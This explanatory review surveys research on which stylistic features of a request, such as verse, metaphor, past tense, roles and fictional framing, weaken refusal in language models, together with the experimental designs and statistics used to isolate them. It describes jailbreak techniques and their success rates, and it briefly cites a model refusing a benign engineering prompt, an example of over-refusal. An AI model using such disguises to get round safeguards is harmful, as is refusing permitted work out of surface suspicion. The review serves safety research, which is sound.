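# Which stylistic features weaken refusal in language models: ablation methods and evidence

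## What does it mean to ablate the style of a request?

Ablating the style of a request means adding or removing one feature of its wording at a time to find out which features change how often a language model refuses it. Developers train these models to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as fraud or weapons. Yet a model may decline a request in plain prose and then answer it once someone rewrites it as a poem, a historical question or a scene in a play. Each of these rewrites changes several features at once. A poem has rhyme and meter, but usually also metaphors, rarer words and odd word order, any of which might affect whether the model refuses.

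A refusal is a response in which the model declines the user's request. Harmful compliance is a response that gives real help with a harmful request. Many responses, such as vague or off-topic answers, are neither. Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts whose responses are labeled unsafe by a judge, usually another language model. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

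### How a model comes to refuse

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection of writing. Safety training comes later, and its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it produces such refusals itself. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model writes its own responses and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

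*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training. In the supervised stage, OpenAI attaches the written safety policy to each prompt, has a reasoning model answer it, discards the unsafe answers, and trains on the rest with the policy removed from the prompts. In the older method, the reinforcement stage rewarded a model for correctly refusing or complying, judged by the intent that the prompt implied. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts asking OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical information. o3 fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

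Their replacement scores the answer rather than the request's apparent intent. The reward is *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, a model trained this way gave safer answers to ambiguous prompts than a matched model trained on refusals, and did about equally well on openly malicious ones. Scoring the answer should make the reward depend less on the request's wording, but the model still learns from a finite set of prompts with their own style. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) lists "how requests are expressed" among the choices developers must make in refusal training. They can't include every rewording, so the training has to generalize from a few examples of each harmful behavior.

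In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the explanation of refusal failure that later papers still start from. Pretraining covers more varied text than safety training, so a model gains abilities that safety training doesn't cover. It can then follow some requests that it hasn't been trained to refuse, a problem they named mismatched generalization. Their clearest example was Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could follow requests encoded this way, and often didn't refuse ones it would have refused in English. They inferred, plausibly, that its safety training contained no such inputs.

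They also proposed a second failure, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies stated justifications, such as an educational purpose, as competing objectives. A fictional scenario might therefore weaken refusal through a different mechanism than rare vocabulary does, and a drop in the refusal rate is not enough to identify the mechanism.

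Ordinary wording can also weaken refusal. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and removed stock phrasing such as "create a list of". For 32 of 36 models, the full query had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the core phrase alone. One weakness of this comparison is that "create a list of healthy snacks" becomes "healthy snacks", which is hardly a request and gives the model less to comply with. But the effect persisted in a separate controlled experiment with synthetic style patterns. Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 harmless instructions, either all asking for lists or all asking for poems, and it became more vulnerable to harmful requests in the same style. Vulnerability seems to depend on the distance between the wordings in which a model has learned to help and those in which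 it has learned to refuse.

Plainly worded harmful requests are no longer a good test of leading models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes near-perfect results on its standard set of disallowed requests, and for GPT-5.6 OpenAI reports on harder conversations representative of real use. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and made fewer unnecessary refusals. Mismatched generalization persists, though. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that current frontier models that refuse a request in chat do not always refuse it when controlling a robot. The study used one wording per task and few trials per condition, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of its size.

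### Goal and framing

Anyone who claims to have changed only the style of a request needs a way to separate style from content. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, write a prompt *X* as

*X* = *S*(*G*, *F*)

*G* is the goal, the task or information the user seeks. *F* is the framing, the language in which the user presents the goal, and *S* is the text that combines the two. A bare statement of the goal has a "null framing".

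The idea comes from framing theory, the study of how presentation changes people's judgments. A treatment with 90% survival and one with 10% mortality are the same treatment, but people respond to them differently. Farzam and colleagues carry this over to a model's choice between complying and refusing:

Π(*X*) = ω(*F*) · (*r* − *b*), and the model complies if Π(*X*) > *U*

The vectors *r* and *b* hold the rewards and penalties of doing the task, with one entry for each consideration. The framing sets the weights ω(*F*), and *U* is a threshold learned in training. Suppose there are two considerations, usefulness and danger, with net values of 2 and −3, and the threshold is 0. Under the null framing both weights are 1, so the sum is −1 and the model refuses. A framing that halves the weight on danger gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the model complies, although the goal is the same.

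This picture is borrowed from theories of human attitudes, and its weights are postulated rather than measured. It also treats all of style as a single *F*, which is enough for the detector of disguised harmful requests that Farzam and colleagues build on it. Stylistic ablation separates *F* into parts and tests which of them change the weights.

Keeping *G* fixed is harder than the notation suggests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of over-refusal, uses levels of rewording that give a rough idea of when the goal changes. At the first level, only the words change, and every entity, event and action stays. At the second, one of these may be dropped, and at the third, several may be. Only the first level preserves the goal. By that standard, "How do I bake a white loaf?" has the same goal as a request for a white bread recipe, but "How do I bake a loaf?" does not. An unintended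 change like this in what the user is requesting is called semantic drift.

Farzam and colleagues point out that many pairings of a goal and a framing produce incoherent or implausible text. For example, a scene in which a nurse checks a patient's dose has no natural place for a bread recipe, so an experimenter who combines them also makes the prompt odd.

### The components, tried on a loaf of bread

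*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) studies requests written in verse and sorts poetic devices into three levels, following the literary theorist Yury Lotman. The linguistic level covers sounds, word choice and syntax; the formal level covers rhyme scheme, meter and stanza; and the semantic level covers imagery and figures of speech. Prose rewordings need a wider list. The table applies seven components, one at a time, to the plain request "Give me a recipe for a loaf of white bread."

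| Component | What it covers | The request with the component added | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pattern | Rhyme, meter and other patterns of sound | "Give me a recipe, simple to read, / for a loaf of white bread, with the steps that I need." | The user now also wants simplicity and steps |
| Figurative language | Metaphor and other non-literal description | "Give me a recipe for a white pillow with a golden crust." | "Loaf" and "bread" are gone |
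| Vocabulary | The choice among rare, archaic, technical or everyday words | "Give me a receipt for a manchet." | A manchet is a particular kind of old English wheat loaf, and the tone is older too |
| Tense and indirection | The time of the verb, and whether the user asks outright | "How did people make a loaf of white bread?" | An order became a question, and a piece of history would answer it |
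| Tone | The attitude toward the reader, such as polite or urgent | "Would you be so kind as to give me a recipe for a loaf of white bread?" | An order became a question, and a longer one |
| Role | An identity given to the model or claimed by the user | "You are a village baker. Give me a recipe for a loaf of white bread." | Expertise and a setting came with the baker |
| Fictional scenario | An invented situation around the request | "Write a scene in which a baker teaches her apprentice to make a loaf of white bread." | Two roles arrived, and the answer is now a scene that may contain no quantities |

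None of the seven additions changes only one feature. Adding a role comes closest, because it leaves the original sentence unchanged. Rhyme is among the worst, because the line must end in a word with the right sound, and that word also adds its own meaning. Sorokoletova and colleagues had the same problem, since replacing a rhyme also altered sound patterns, syntax, rhythm and word choice.

Losing a word to the rhyme is harmless in a request about bread. In a harmful request, the lost word may be a lexical trigger, a word or phrase that raises the chance of refusal by itself. If refusals then fall, the experimenter will attribute to the rhyme an effect of the changed vocabulary. The metaphor in the table also removes the plain word, but an experimenter can put it back, as in "a recipe for a loaf of white bread, a white pillow with a golden crust". Comparing the two versions separates the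 effect of adding a metaphor from the effect of losing the plain word. Factorial designs, which test every combination of components, extend that comparison to the whole list.

A few sentences on how medieval households baked would be a fair reply to the past-tense question, and a warm exchange about kneading would be one to the fictional scene. Neither reply is a recipe, but a study that counts only refusals would treat both as full compliance.

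### Ablating a prompt and ablating a model

The same literature also uses "ablation" for a different operation. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers treat as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal in the chat models it examined depends on one direction in that space, and that removing this direction from the activations, a procedure called "directional ablation", makes the models refuse far less.

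Stylistic ablation alters the prompt and leaves the model unchanged, so it also works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot access. Directional ablation alters the model's internals while the prompt stays fixed. By suppressing refusal this way, researchers can learn what it depends on once the model is computing it, but not why a poem failed to trigger it.

Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal and related non-compliance and found that many of them differed substantially. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in categories such as incomplete questions. Joad and colleagues use "style" to mean the manner in which a model refuses,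 not the wording of the request. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse by three methods and found that the method changed how the models compute refusal internally. The results of a stylistic ablation on only one model may therefore not hold for others.

### One repair or many

If a single component of style accounted for most of the weakening in refusal, developers could train models on harmful requests with that component, paired with refusals. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tried this for tense. Harmful requests in the past tense had a 74% attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, counting a request as a success if any of 20 rewordings got an unsafe answer. They fine-tuned the model on 394 past-tense requests with refusals, mixed with ordinary conversations, and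 tested it on harmful behaviors that were not in the training data.

| Share of refusal examples in the training mix | ASR, past tense | Over-refusal on borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The targeted repair works, but its drawbacks grow quickly. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned on list and poem instructions and similarly found that a small amount of safety data protected the model best when the safety data matched the style of the fine-tuning data. Both repairs require developers to know the style in advance.

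If many components contribute, training on each one alone covers few of the possible combinations. With seven components, each present or absent, it covers seven of 2⁷ = 128. Whether the other combinations matter depends on whether components interact, that is, whether one component's effect changes when another is present. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from the hypothesis that models which withstand single techniques can fail against several together. For verse, Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude from tests on one model, Qwen3-14B, that no single device is decisive.

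Broader training may then work better. *CHASE* (2026) reports that training a model on varied, automatically discovered rewrites makes it more broadly robust than training it on fixed templates. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also point to defenses that inspect the model's output or internal representations, because rejecting a harmful answer seems easier than guarding against every input that could lead to one.

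## How much does rewriting requests as poems change refusal?

The search for the stylistic features that weaken refusal began in November 2025, when Icaro Lab, a research group linked to Sapienza University of Rome and the Italian company DEXAI, compared how 25 language models respond to the same harmful requests in prose and in verse. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse. However, few models were close to the verse average, and the experiment can't show that the verse itself caused the increase.

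### The benchmark in prose and in verse

The requests came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers hazards such as violent crime, defamation and invasion of privacy. The lab had a language model turn 1,200 of them into poems, using the same instructions each time. It then sent both versions to models from nine providers, each as a single message under the provider's default safety settings. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, judged the responses by majority vote. People also labeled a sample and settled disagreements.

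The judges marked a response unsafe if it contained instructions, technical details or other substantial help with the harm. They marked both refusals and harmless discussions of a poem's imagery as safe, so a model can stop refusing without its ASR rising.

| Provider | Change (percentage points, rounded) | ASR, prose (%) | ASR, verse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +62 | 9.9 | 72.0 |
| Google | +57 | 8.9 | 65.8 |
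| Qwen | +56 | 6.3 | 62.2 |
| Mistral AI | +49 | 21.9 | 70.7 |
| Moonshot AI | +46 | 6.1 | 52.2 |
| Meta | +38 | 8.3 | 46.5 |
| xAI | +23 | 11.9 | 35.0 |
| OpenAI | +7 | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic | +3 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| All 25 models | +35 | 8.1 | 43.1 |

Twelve models had an attack success rate (ASR) above 55% when requests were written as poems. Seven, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, stayed below 10%. One of OpenAI's five models, the small open-weight gpt-oss-20b, accounts for more than half of the company's average increase. Its ASR rose from 3.88% in prose to 23.26% in verse, while GPT-5's rose from 1.10% to 6.14%.

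Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model in the test, was slightly safer when requests were written in verse. Its ASR fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 unsafe responses to about 7. The lab wrote that every type of model it tested became more vulnerable, which is true of the provider averages but not of this model.

A model's results on plain requests poorly predicted its results on poems. Qwen3-Max and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.93% and 2.27% in prose but were 55 percentage points apart in verse. Whether a model was proprietary also mattered little. Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 66.73%, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b reached 8.94%. The lab attributes the differences to each provider's safety training. This is plausible, but the lab didn't compare training methods directly.

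### Where "18 times" comes from

The study's best-known claim is that verse raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 18 times. Only Qwen3-Max fits that figure. Its ASR was 2.93% for prose and 55.44% for verse, a ratio of about 18.9. The ratio of the averages over all 25 models is 5.3.

Ratios like these depend heavily on the starting rate. GPT-5's ASR rose by a factor of 5.6, while Mistral Large's rose by a factor of only 3.3, from 20.81% to 69.42%. Yet verse produced about 49 more unsafe answers per 100 requests from Mistral Large and 5 more from GPT-5. The difference in percentage points is therefore the better measure of how much more harmful help a model gives when requests are reworded.

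The lab also compared verse with the jailbreaks that MLCommons applies to its benchmark, which are rewordings designed to get around refusal. Those raised the ASR from 20.11% to 39.93%, a smaller increase than verse produced. But MLCommons used its own judging system, and the two evaluations differ by 12 points even on the plain requests, so it's hard to conclude that verse is more effective.

Verse had an effect in every hazard category of the benchmark. The largest increase was for privacy, from 8.07% to 52.78%, and the smallest was for sexual content, from 11.90% to 36.54%. The lab took this consistency as a sign that poetic form drives the effect regardless of topic, but a rewriting step that made every request less direct would produce the same consistency.

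### The hand-written poems

The lab also tested 20 poems that its members wrote in English and Italian, covering four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. The average ASR across models was 62%, ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 20 poems, a single response changes a model's ASR by 5 percentage points.

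The 62% isn't comparable with the 8.08% for benchmark prose, because the underlying requests are different. The lab's tables include no prose versions of the 20 poems, so we can't tell how much the verse added. The poems were also curated, and if the lab kept those that worked best, the average overstates how well a typical poem would work. In eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, said that he and five colleagues had worked on the poems and that the results might instead be understated "because we are bad poets".

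A later experiment from the same lab shows why the lack of a prose comparison matters. Sorokoletova and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 20 pairs of prose and verse requests covering the same four kinds of risk, and labeled the responses by hand. The model gave unsafe answers to 6 of the prose requests (30%) and 7 of the poems (35%). They don't identify these as the curated poems, and 20 pairs are too few to rule out an effect of 20 or even 30 percentage points. Still, without the prose result, a reader might have attributed most of the 35% to the poetry.

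On a larger set, the same model behaved much more like the models in the original study. Sorokoletova and colleagues tested it on about 1,200 AILuminate requests and their automatically written verse versions, and its ASR rose from 10.44% in prose to 46.92% in verse. Its ASR in verse was fairly similar on the small set, but its ASR in prose was much higher there.

### Why the design cannot name the cause

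The lab acknowledged that it had not isolated which parts of poetic structure weaken refusal. It named figurative language, meter, unusual vocabulary and narrative framing as candidates and left the question to later work. Yet it also concluded that changing a request's surface form alone is enough to make safety training fail. That conclusion holds only if the rewriting changed nothing except the form.

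The rewriting in the original study probably changed more than the form of the requests. In the published instructions for their own 1,200 poems, Sorokoletova and colleagues told the rewriting model to disguise the request as well as put it in verse. The original study came from the same lab and used the same benchmark and number of poems, so its instructions were probably similar.

For example, someone asked to put "Give me a recipe for a loaf of white bread" into verse could write a rhyming couplet that still mentions a recipe and a loaf. If also asked to disguise the request, they might describe a pale cloud that swells in the warmth and hardens to gold, without mentioning bread. If a model treated the second poem differently from the original sentence, the cause could be the verse, the indirection, or both.

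Separating the effect of verse from that of indirectness would take two more versions of each request, one in direct verse and one in indirect prose. The original comparison has neither, so its 35-point increase combines both effects. The poems probably differed from the prose in other ways too, such as length, since the poems by Sorokoletova and colleagues were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose.

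Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, similarly objected that the lab had treated "poeticity" as a single thing, without controlling for meter, rhyme, line breaks or figures of speech. The models might be reacting to verse, or simply to language that is more complex and less familiar than usual.

Queiroz also suggested that experimental prose in the tradition of Gertrude Stein and James Joyce, which breaks the conventions of ordinary writing without being verse, might work better than poetry as a jailbreak. Such prose would also make a good control. If equally strange prose weakened refusal as much as poems did, meter and line breaks would not be necessary for the effect.

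He also objects that language models both wrote the benchmark poems and judged the responses, which risks circularity. In the later experiment by Sorokoletova and colleagues, one model, DeepSeek-R1, was used for both. Another of his objections is that the lab withheld the poems for safety reasons, which is understandable but prevents outsiders from checking whether each poem still contained the same request as its prose original.

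Queiroz proposed a protocol for Portuguese that would vary the meter from lines of seven syllables to lines of twelve. An experimenter would first have to fix a rule for counting syllables, because the same Portuguese line can have nine or ten depending on how a reader merges neighboring vowels. He reported no measurements, so his suggestion that models may be more vulnerable in Portuguese than in English is a conjecture.

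### Do smaller models refuse more?

The lab reported that smaller models resisted poems better than larger ones from the same provider. The GPT-5 models fit this pattern well, with an ASR on the benchmark poems of 1.47% for GPT-5 nano, 3.73% for GPT-5 mini and 6.14% for GPT-5. The three models ranked in the same order on the hand-written poems.

Other families don't consistently show this pattern of larger models being more vulnerable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was more vulnerable than the larger gpt-oss-120b on both sets of poems. Qwen3-32B was more vulnerable than the larger Qwen3-Max on the benchmark poems but less vulnerable on the hand-written ones. The three Gemini 2.5 models were within two points of each other on the benchmark poems. The lab said its explanations for the pattern needed further testing.

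One explanation is that smaller models can't work out what a metaphorical poem is asking for. In that case they aren't refusing more often, because the judges would count a confused but harmless answer as safe. Harmless poems would test this. If a small model answers the poem about the pale cloud with a bread recipe as reliably as a larger model in the same family does, poor comprehension is not the reason.

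Alternatively, smaller models may decline any input that looks strange. In that case, the small model would over-refuse the same harmless poems, turning down requests in verse that it accepts in prose, and would do so more often than the large one.

The lab also suggested that more capable models engage more deeply with complex language and then give safety rules less priority. To test this, an experimenter could ask each model to restate a harmful poem in plain words, then compare its responses to the poem and to its own restatement. If a model answers the poem but refuses the restatement, it understood the request, so the poetic form must have interfered with refusal. If the lab's explanation is right, this should happen more often in larger models.

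The effect of model size may be specific to verse. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) reported a 71.3% attack success rate across 26 models for requests embedded in narratives, with no substantial difference by model size.

### Newer models and other literary styles

All of the verse results above are for models from 2025 or earlier, and published tests of verse on models released in 2026 are hard to find. The nearest evidence is from *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on AILuminate requests rewritten in five styles borrowed from literature, philosophy and theology. None of the styles were verse. The ASR was 3.84% for the original requests and between 36.8% and 64.7% for the rewrites, depending on the style.

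These rewrites change even more than the poems did, because each also gives the model a text to interpret, so they are weak evidence about style. But five models appear under the same names in this test and in the verse study, so comparing their results shows whether resistance to poems carries over to other unusual wordings.

| Model | ASR, benchmark poems (%) | ASR, humanities rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|
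| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 25.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.9 | 55.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.3 | 59.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.4 | 63.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6 | 61.5 |

Much of the resistance to poems did not carry over. The models that did best on poems worsened the most, and gpt-oss-120b, which had one of the safest results in the verse study, gave unsafe answers more than half the time. Galisai and colleagues told their judges to mark uncertain cases as unsafe, which may explain part of the increase but probably not all of it.

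The differences between providers partly persisted. Anthropic again had the lowest ASR, at 16.7%, but OpenAI, which had been close behind on poems, was at about 42%. The size pattern was reversed among Anthropic's models. The smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a higher ASR than the newer Claude Opus 4.6 (15.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (9.2%).

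## How can the effect of one stylistic feature be isolated?

The 35-point rise from prose to verse measures the combined effect of everything that changed when a language model turned the requests into poems. Isolating the effect of one feature requires versions of the same request that differ in that feature and, ideally, in nothing else. Experimenters use four designs, listed here from weakest to strongest.

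| Design | What the experimenter compares | Versions per request, for 7 components |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-style comparison | The plain request and the fully styled one | 2 |
| Removal | The fully styled request, with and without one component | 8 |
| Addition | The plain request, with and without one component | 8 |
| Full factorial | Every combination of components | 128 |

The verse study compared whole styles. To test one component at a time, researchers can remove it from a styled request or add it to a plain one. Adding usually isolates the effect slightly better, because a plain request has no other stylistic components that the edit could disturb, but both designs leave most combinations untested. A full factorial design tests every combination. It requires 2ᵏ versions of each request for *k* components, but it also measures how much the effect of one component depends on the others.

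### Two features, four versions

Suppose an experimenter writes four versions of each of 100 harmful requests. One version has a metaphor, one has substituted vocabulary (less familiar words in place of the plain ones), one has both, and one has neither. The numbers in the table are invented, and a harmless request illustrates the four versions.

| Version | The pattern on a harmless request | Harmful compliance out of 100 (invented) |
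|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | "Give me a recipe for a loaf of white bread." | 8 |
| Metaphor only | "Give me a recipe for a loaf of white bread, a pillow with a golden crust." | 10 |
| Substituted vocabulary only | "Give me a receipt for a manchet." | 20 |
| Both | "Give me a receipt for a manchet, a pillow with a golden crust." | 44 |

Adding a metaphor to the plain request raises harmful compliance from 8 to 10, but removing the metaphor from the fully styled request lowers it from 44 to 20. An experimenter who ran only the addition test would conclude that metaphor hardly matters, while one who ran only the removal test would attribute 24 points of the style's 36-point effect to metaphor.

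Both measurements are correct. In this example, metaphor has little effect while the plain words are present and a large effect once they are removed. This could happen if the plain words include lexical triggers, which would make the model refuse with or without a metaphor.

Write *Y* for the compliance count, with one subscript for metaphor and then one for vocabulary, each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A simple effect is the effect of one feature while the other stays fixed:

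*Y*₁₀ − *Y*₀₀ = 10 − 8 = 2 (plain vocabulary)

*Y*₁₁ − *Y*₀₁ = 44 − 20 = 24 (substituted vocabulary)

The main effect is the average of the simple effects, and the interaction is the difference between them:

Main effect = ½[(*Y*₁₀ − *Y*₀₀) + (*Y*₁₁ − *Y*₀₁)] = 13

Interaction = (*Y*₁₁ − *Y*₀₁) − (*Y*₁₀ − *Y*₀₀) = 22

For vocabulary, the simple effects are 12 and 34, the main effect is 23, and the interaction is again 22. Because of the interaction, the one-at-a-time tests don't add up to the 36 points that the whole style produces. The effects of adding each feature separately sum to only 2 + 12 = 14 points, because neither test includes the 22 points that need both features. The effects of removing each separately sum to 24 + 34 = 58, because both tests include those 22 points.

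The main effect of 13 doesn't match the effect in any version of the request, so a paper that reports only main effects leaves out the most useful result. It also helps to check whether an interaction depends on the scale. This one doesn't, since metaphor multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.3 with plain vocabulary and 3.1 with substituted vocabulary.

### Factorial experiments in practice

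Testing one feature at a time can miss interactions between features. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) showed this on harmless prompts in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, a factorial experiment. They gave five OpenAI models 164 programming problems in 27 versions, crossing three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, and predicted the pass rate for each combination by adding the separate effects of its parts. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, combinations of all three constraints had pass rates 3 to 12 percentage points below the prediction, even though some of the constraints were neutral or helpful on their own. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern, and o3-mini did better with structured formats.

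The 12.2-point shortfall is the most extreme of 40 results (eight combinations on five models), so it probably overstates the true value. Jadhav and colleagues call the shortfall a three-way interaction, but their formula subtracts only the constraints' separate effects, so the result also includes the interactions between each pair. In a study of refusal itself, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested eight versions of role-play prompts and also found that the effect of a component depends on the others.

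Few experimenters can test 128 versions of every request, so they have to choose which components to vary. *Green Shielding* (2026), a study of how users' phrasing affects model behavior, prioritized factors that could vary without requiring another factor to be present. Some plausible candidates were still hard to isolate. In poetry, this rule would exclude end rhyme as a separate component because it requires line breaks.

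### Could the flips be chance?

Every request appears in every version, so the experimenter can compare responses to the same request with and without the component. A pair of responses is a flip when only one gives harmful compliance. If *b* flips show compliance only with the component and *c* show it only without, the effect over *N* pairs is (*b* − *c*)/*N*.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, compares *b* with *c* and ignores the pairs that agree. If the component had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. When all the flips go the same way, it is

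*p* = 2 × (½)ᵇ⁺ᶜ

If five of 30 pairs flip one way and none flip back, *p* = 2/32 = 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A sixth flip the same way would give 0.031. The formula doesn't use the total number of pairs, so five flips out of 3,000 would give the same *p*-value, though the effect would be much smaller. In the worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), which has only 20 pairs, a new method fixes eight errors and introduces one. Those nine flips give *p* = 0.039, stronger evidence than five flips in 30 pairs.

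For larger samples, many papers use an approximation, χ² = (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), which gives *p* = 0.025 for the five flips. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) describe exact methods as overly conservative and say that approximate ones often exceed their intended rate of false positives. They favor a compromise, the mid-*p* test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives *p* = 0.031 for the five flips. Because the same data can be significant under one version of the test and not another, experimenters should choose a version before they see the results.

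Compliance rates alone don't determine the *p*-value. A rise from 8 to 10 compliant responses could come from two flips toward compliance and none back (*p* = 0.5), or from nine toward compliance and seven back. Papers should report the number of flips in each direction.

An interaction involves four versions, so McNemar's test can't assess it. *SameFact* (2026), a study of how AI agents respond to safety-relevant facts, used a bootstrap instead. It redrew its 300 pairs at random 100,000 times, keeping each pair's responses together, and recalculated the interaction each time. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the estimate is.

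Testing many components also raises the risk of a false positive. If seven components have no effect and the experimenter tests each at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30% (for independent tests). A stricter threshold for each test reduces that risk but requires more requests to detect the same effect.

### How many requests does a test need?

The sample-size formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, makes it possible to plan for this. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level, it comes to roughly

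*N* = 7.85 × (*d* − *e*²)/*e*²

where *e* is the effect and *d* is the share of pairs that flip in either direction. In the invented example, the 24-point effect of metaphor needs about 25 requests if no responses flip back, and about 39 if 5% do. The 2-point effect needs about 385 requests if none flip back, and about 1,560 if 3% do.

Small ablations can therefore detect only large effects. With 30 pairs and the exact test, a significant result requires at least six flips toward compliance if none flip back. To have an 80% chance of seeing six, the true flip rate would have to be about 25%. If the four versions are equally noisy, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many requests as detecting a main effect of the same size, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large.

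Pairing the responses reduces the number of prompts needed. Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that an unpaired formula typically required 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired one. But a common shortcut, adjusting an unpaired calculator's result for pairing, can give half the correct number. For one comparison of 65% with 60%, it gave 515 prompts instead of 1,028.

When the number of requests is fixed, experimenters can at least report what effects they can detect with it. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark on authorization for AI agents, has 45 scenarios per comparison. It lists, for each possible number of flips, how uneven the split between the two directions must be to count as significant. With ten flips, the split must be at least nine to one.

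### Placebo rewrites and reruns

Even a significant difference between two versions may not come from the feature under study. A language model that rewrites a text often changes more than the instruction mentions. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting bias for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel shouldn't affect a review's score. But GPT-4o also corrected the typos when it rewrote the reviews, so comparing originals with rewrites produced a false effect that grew with the number of typos.

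Rewriting twice removed the bias. GPT-4o first changed the feature and then changed it back, and the effect was estimated by comparing the two rewrites. Both rewrites had lost the original text's typos, and the estimated effect was close to zero, as it should have been.

A placebo rewrite applies the same idea to refusal. To test metaphor, the experimenter has the model that writes the metaphorical versions also reword each request without a metaphor. For example, "Give me a recipe for a loaf of white bread" might become "Share a recipe for a white loaf of bread". If harmful compliance rises from 8 to 10 with both the placebo and the metaphorical version, the metaphor had no additional effect.

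The correction works only if two assumptions made by Reber and colleagues hold. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must not interact with the feature itself. Both assumptions are doubtful for refusal. A model that adds a metaphor may drop a lexical trigger that it would keep in a placebo, and the invented example shows how much such a loss could change the effect of the metaphor. A placebo also doesn't remove semantic drift that only the metaphor causes.

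Rerunning the unchanged prompt measures the randomness of the model and the judge. Models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, running each prompt five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled the responses as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, 5 to 12% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model, compared with 13 to 24% at temperature 1.0.

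Some of these flips are only between refusal and partial compliance, and some come from inconsistent labeling by the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labeled them inconsistently for nine of those prompts. Repeated runs reduce the noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the majority label from five runs for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 but only 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

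An experiment needs both controls because a rerun measures only randomness, while a placebo rewrite measures the combined effect of randomness and rewording. If the placebo produces many more flips than the rerun, rewording causes flips even without the tested feature.

### What happens when the experimenter selects prompts by outcome?

Random flips in opposite directions tend to cancel only if the experimenter keeps all the requests. Suppose a model always refuses 80 of 100 requests and answers each of the other 20 half the time. A first run would produce about 90 refusals and 10 harmful answers.

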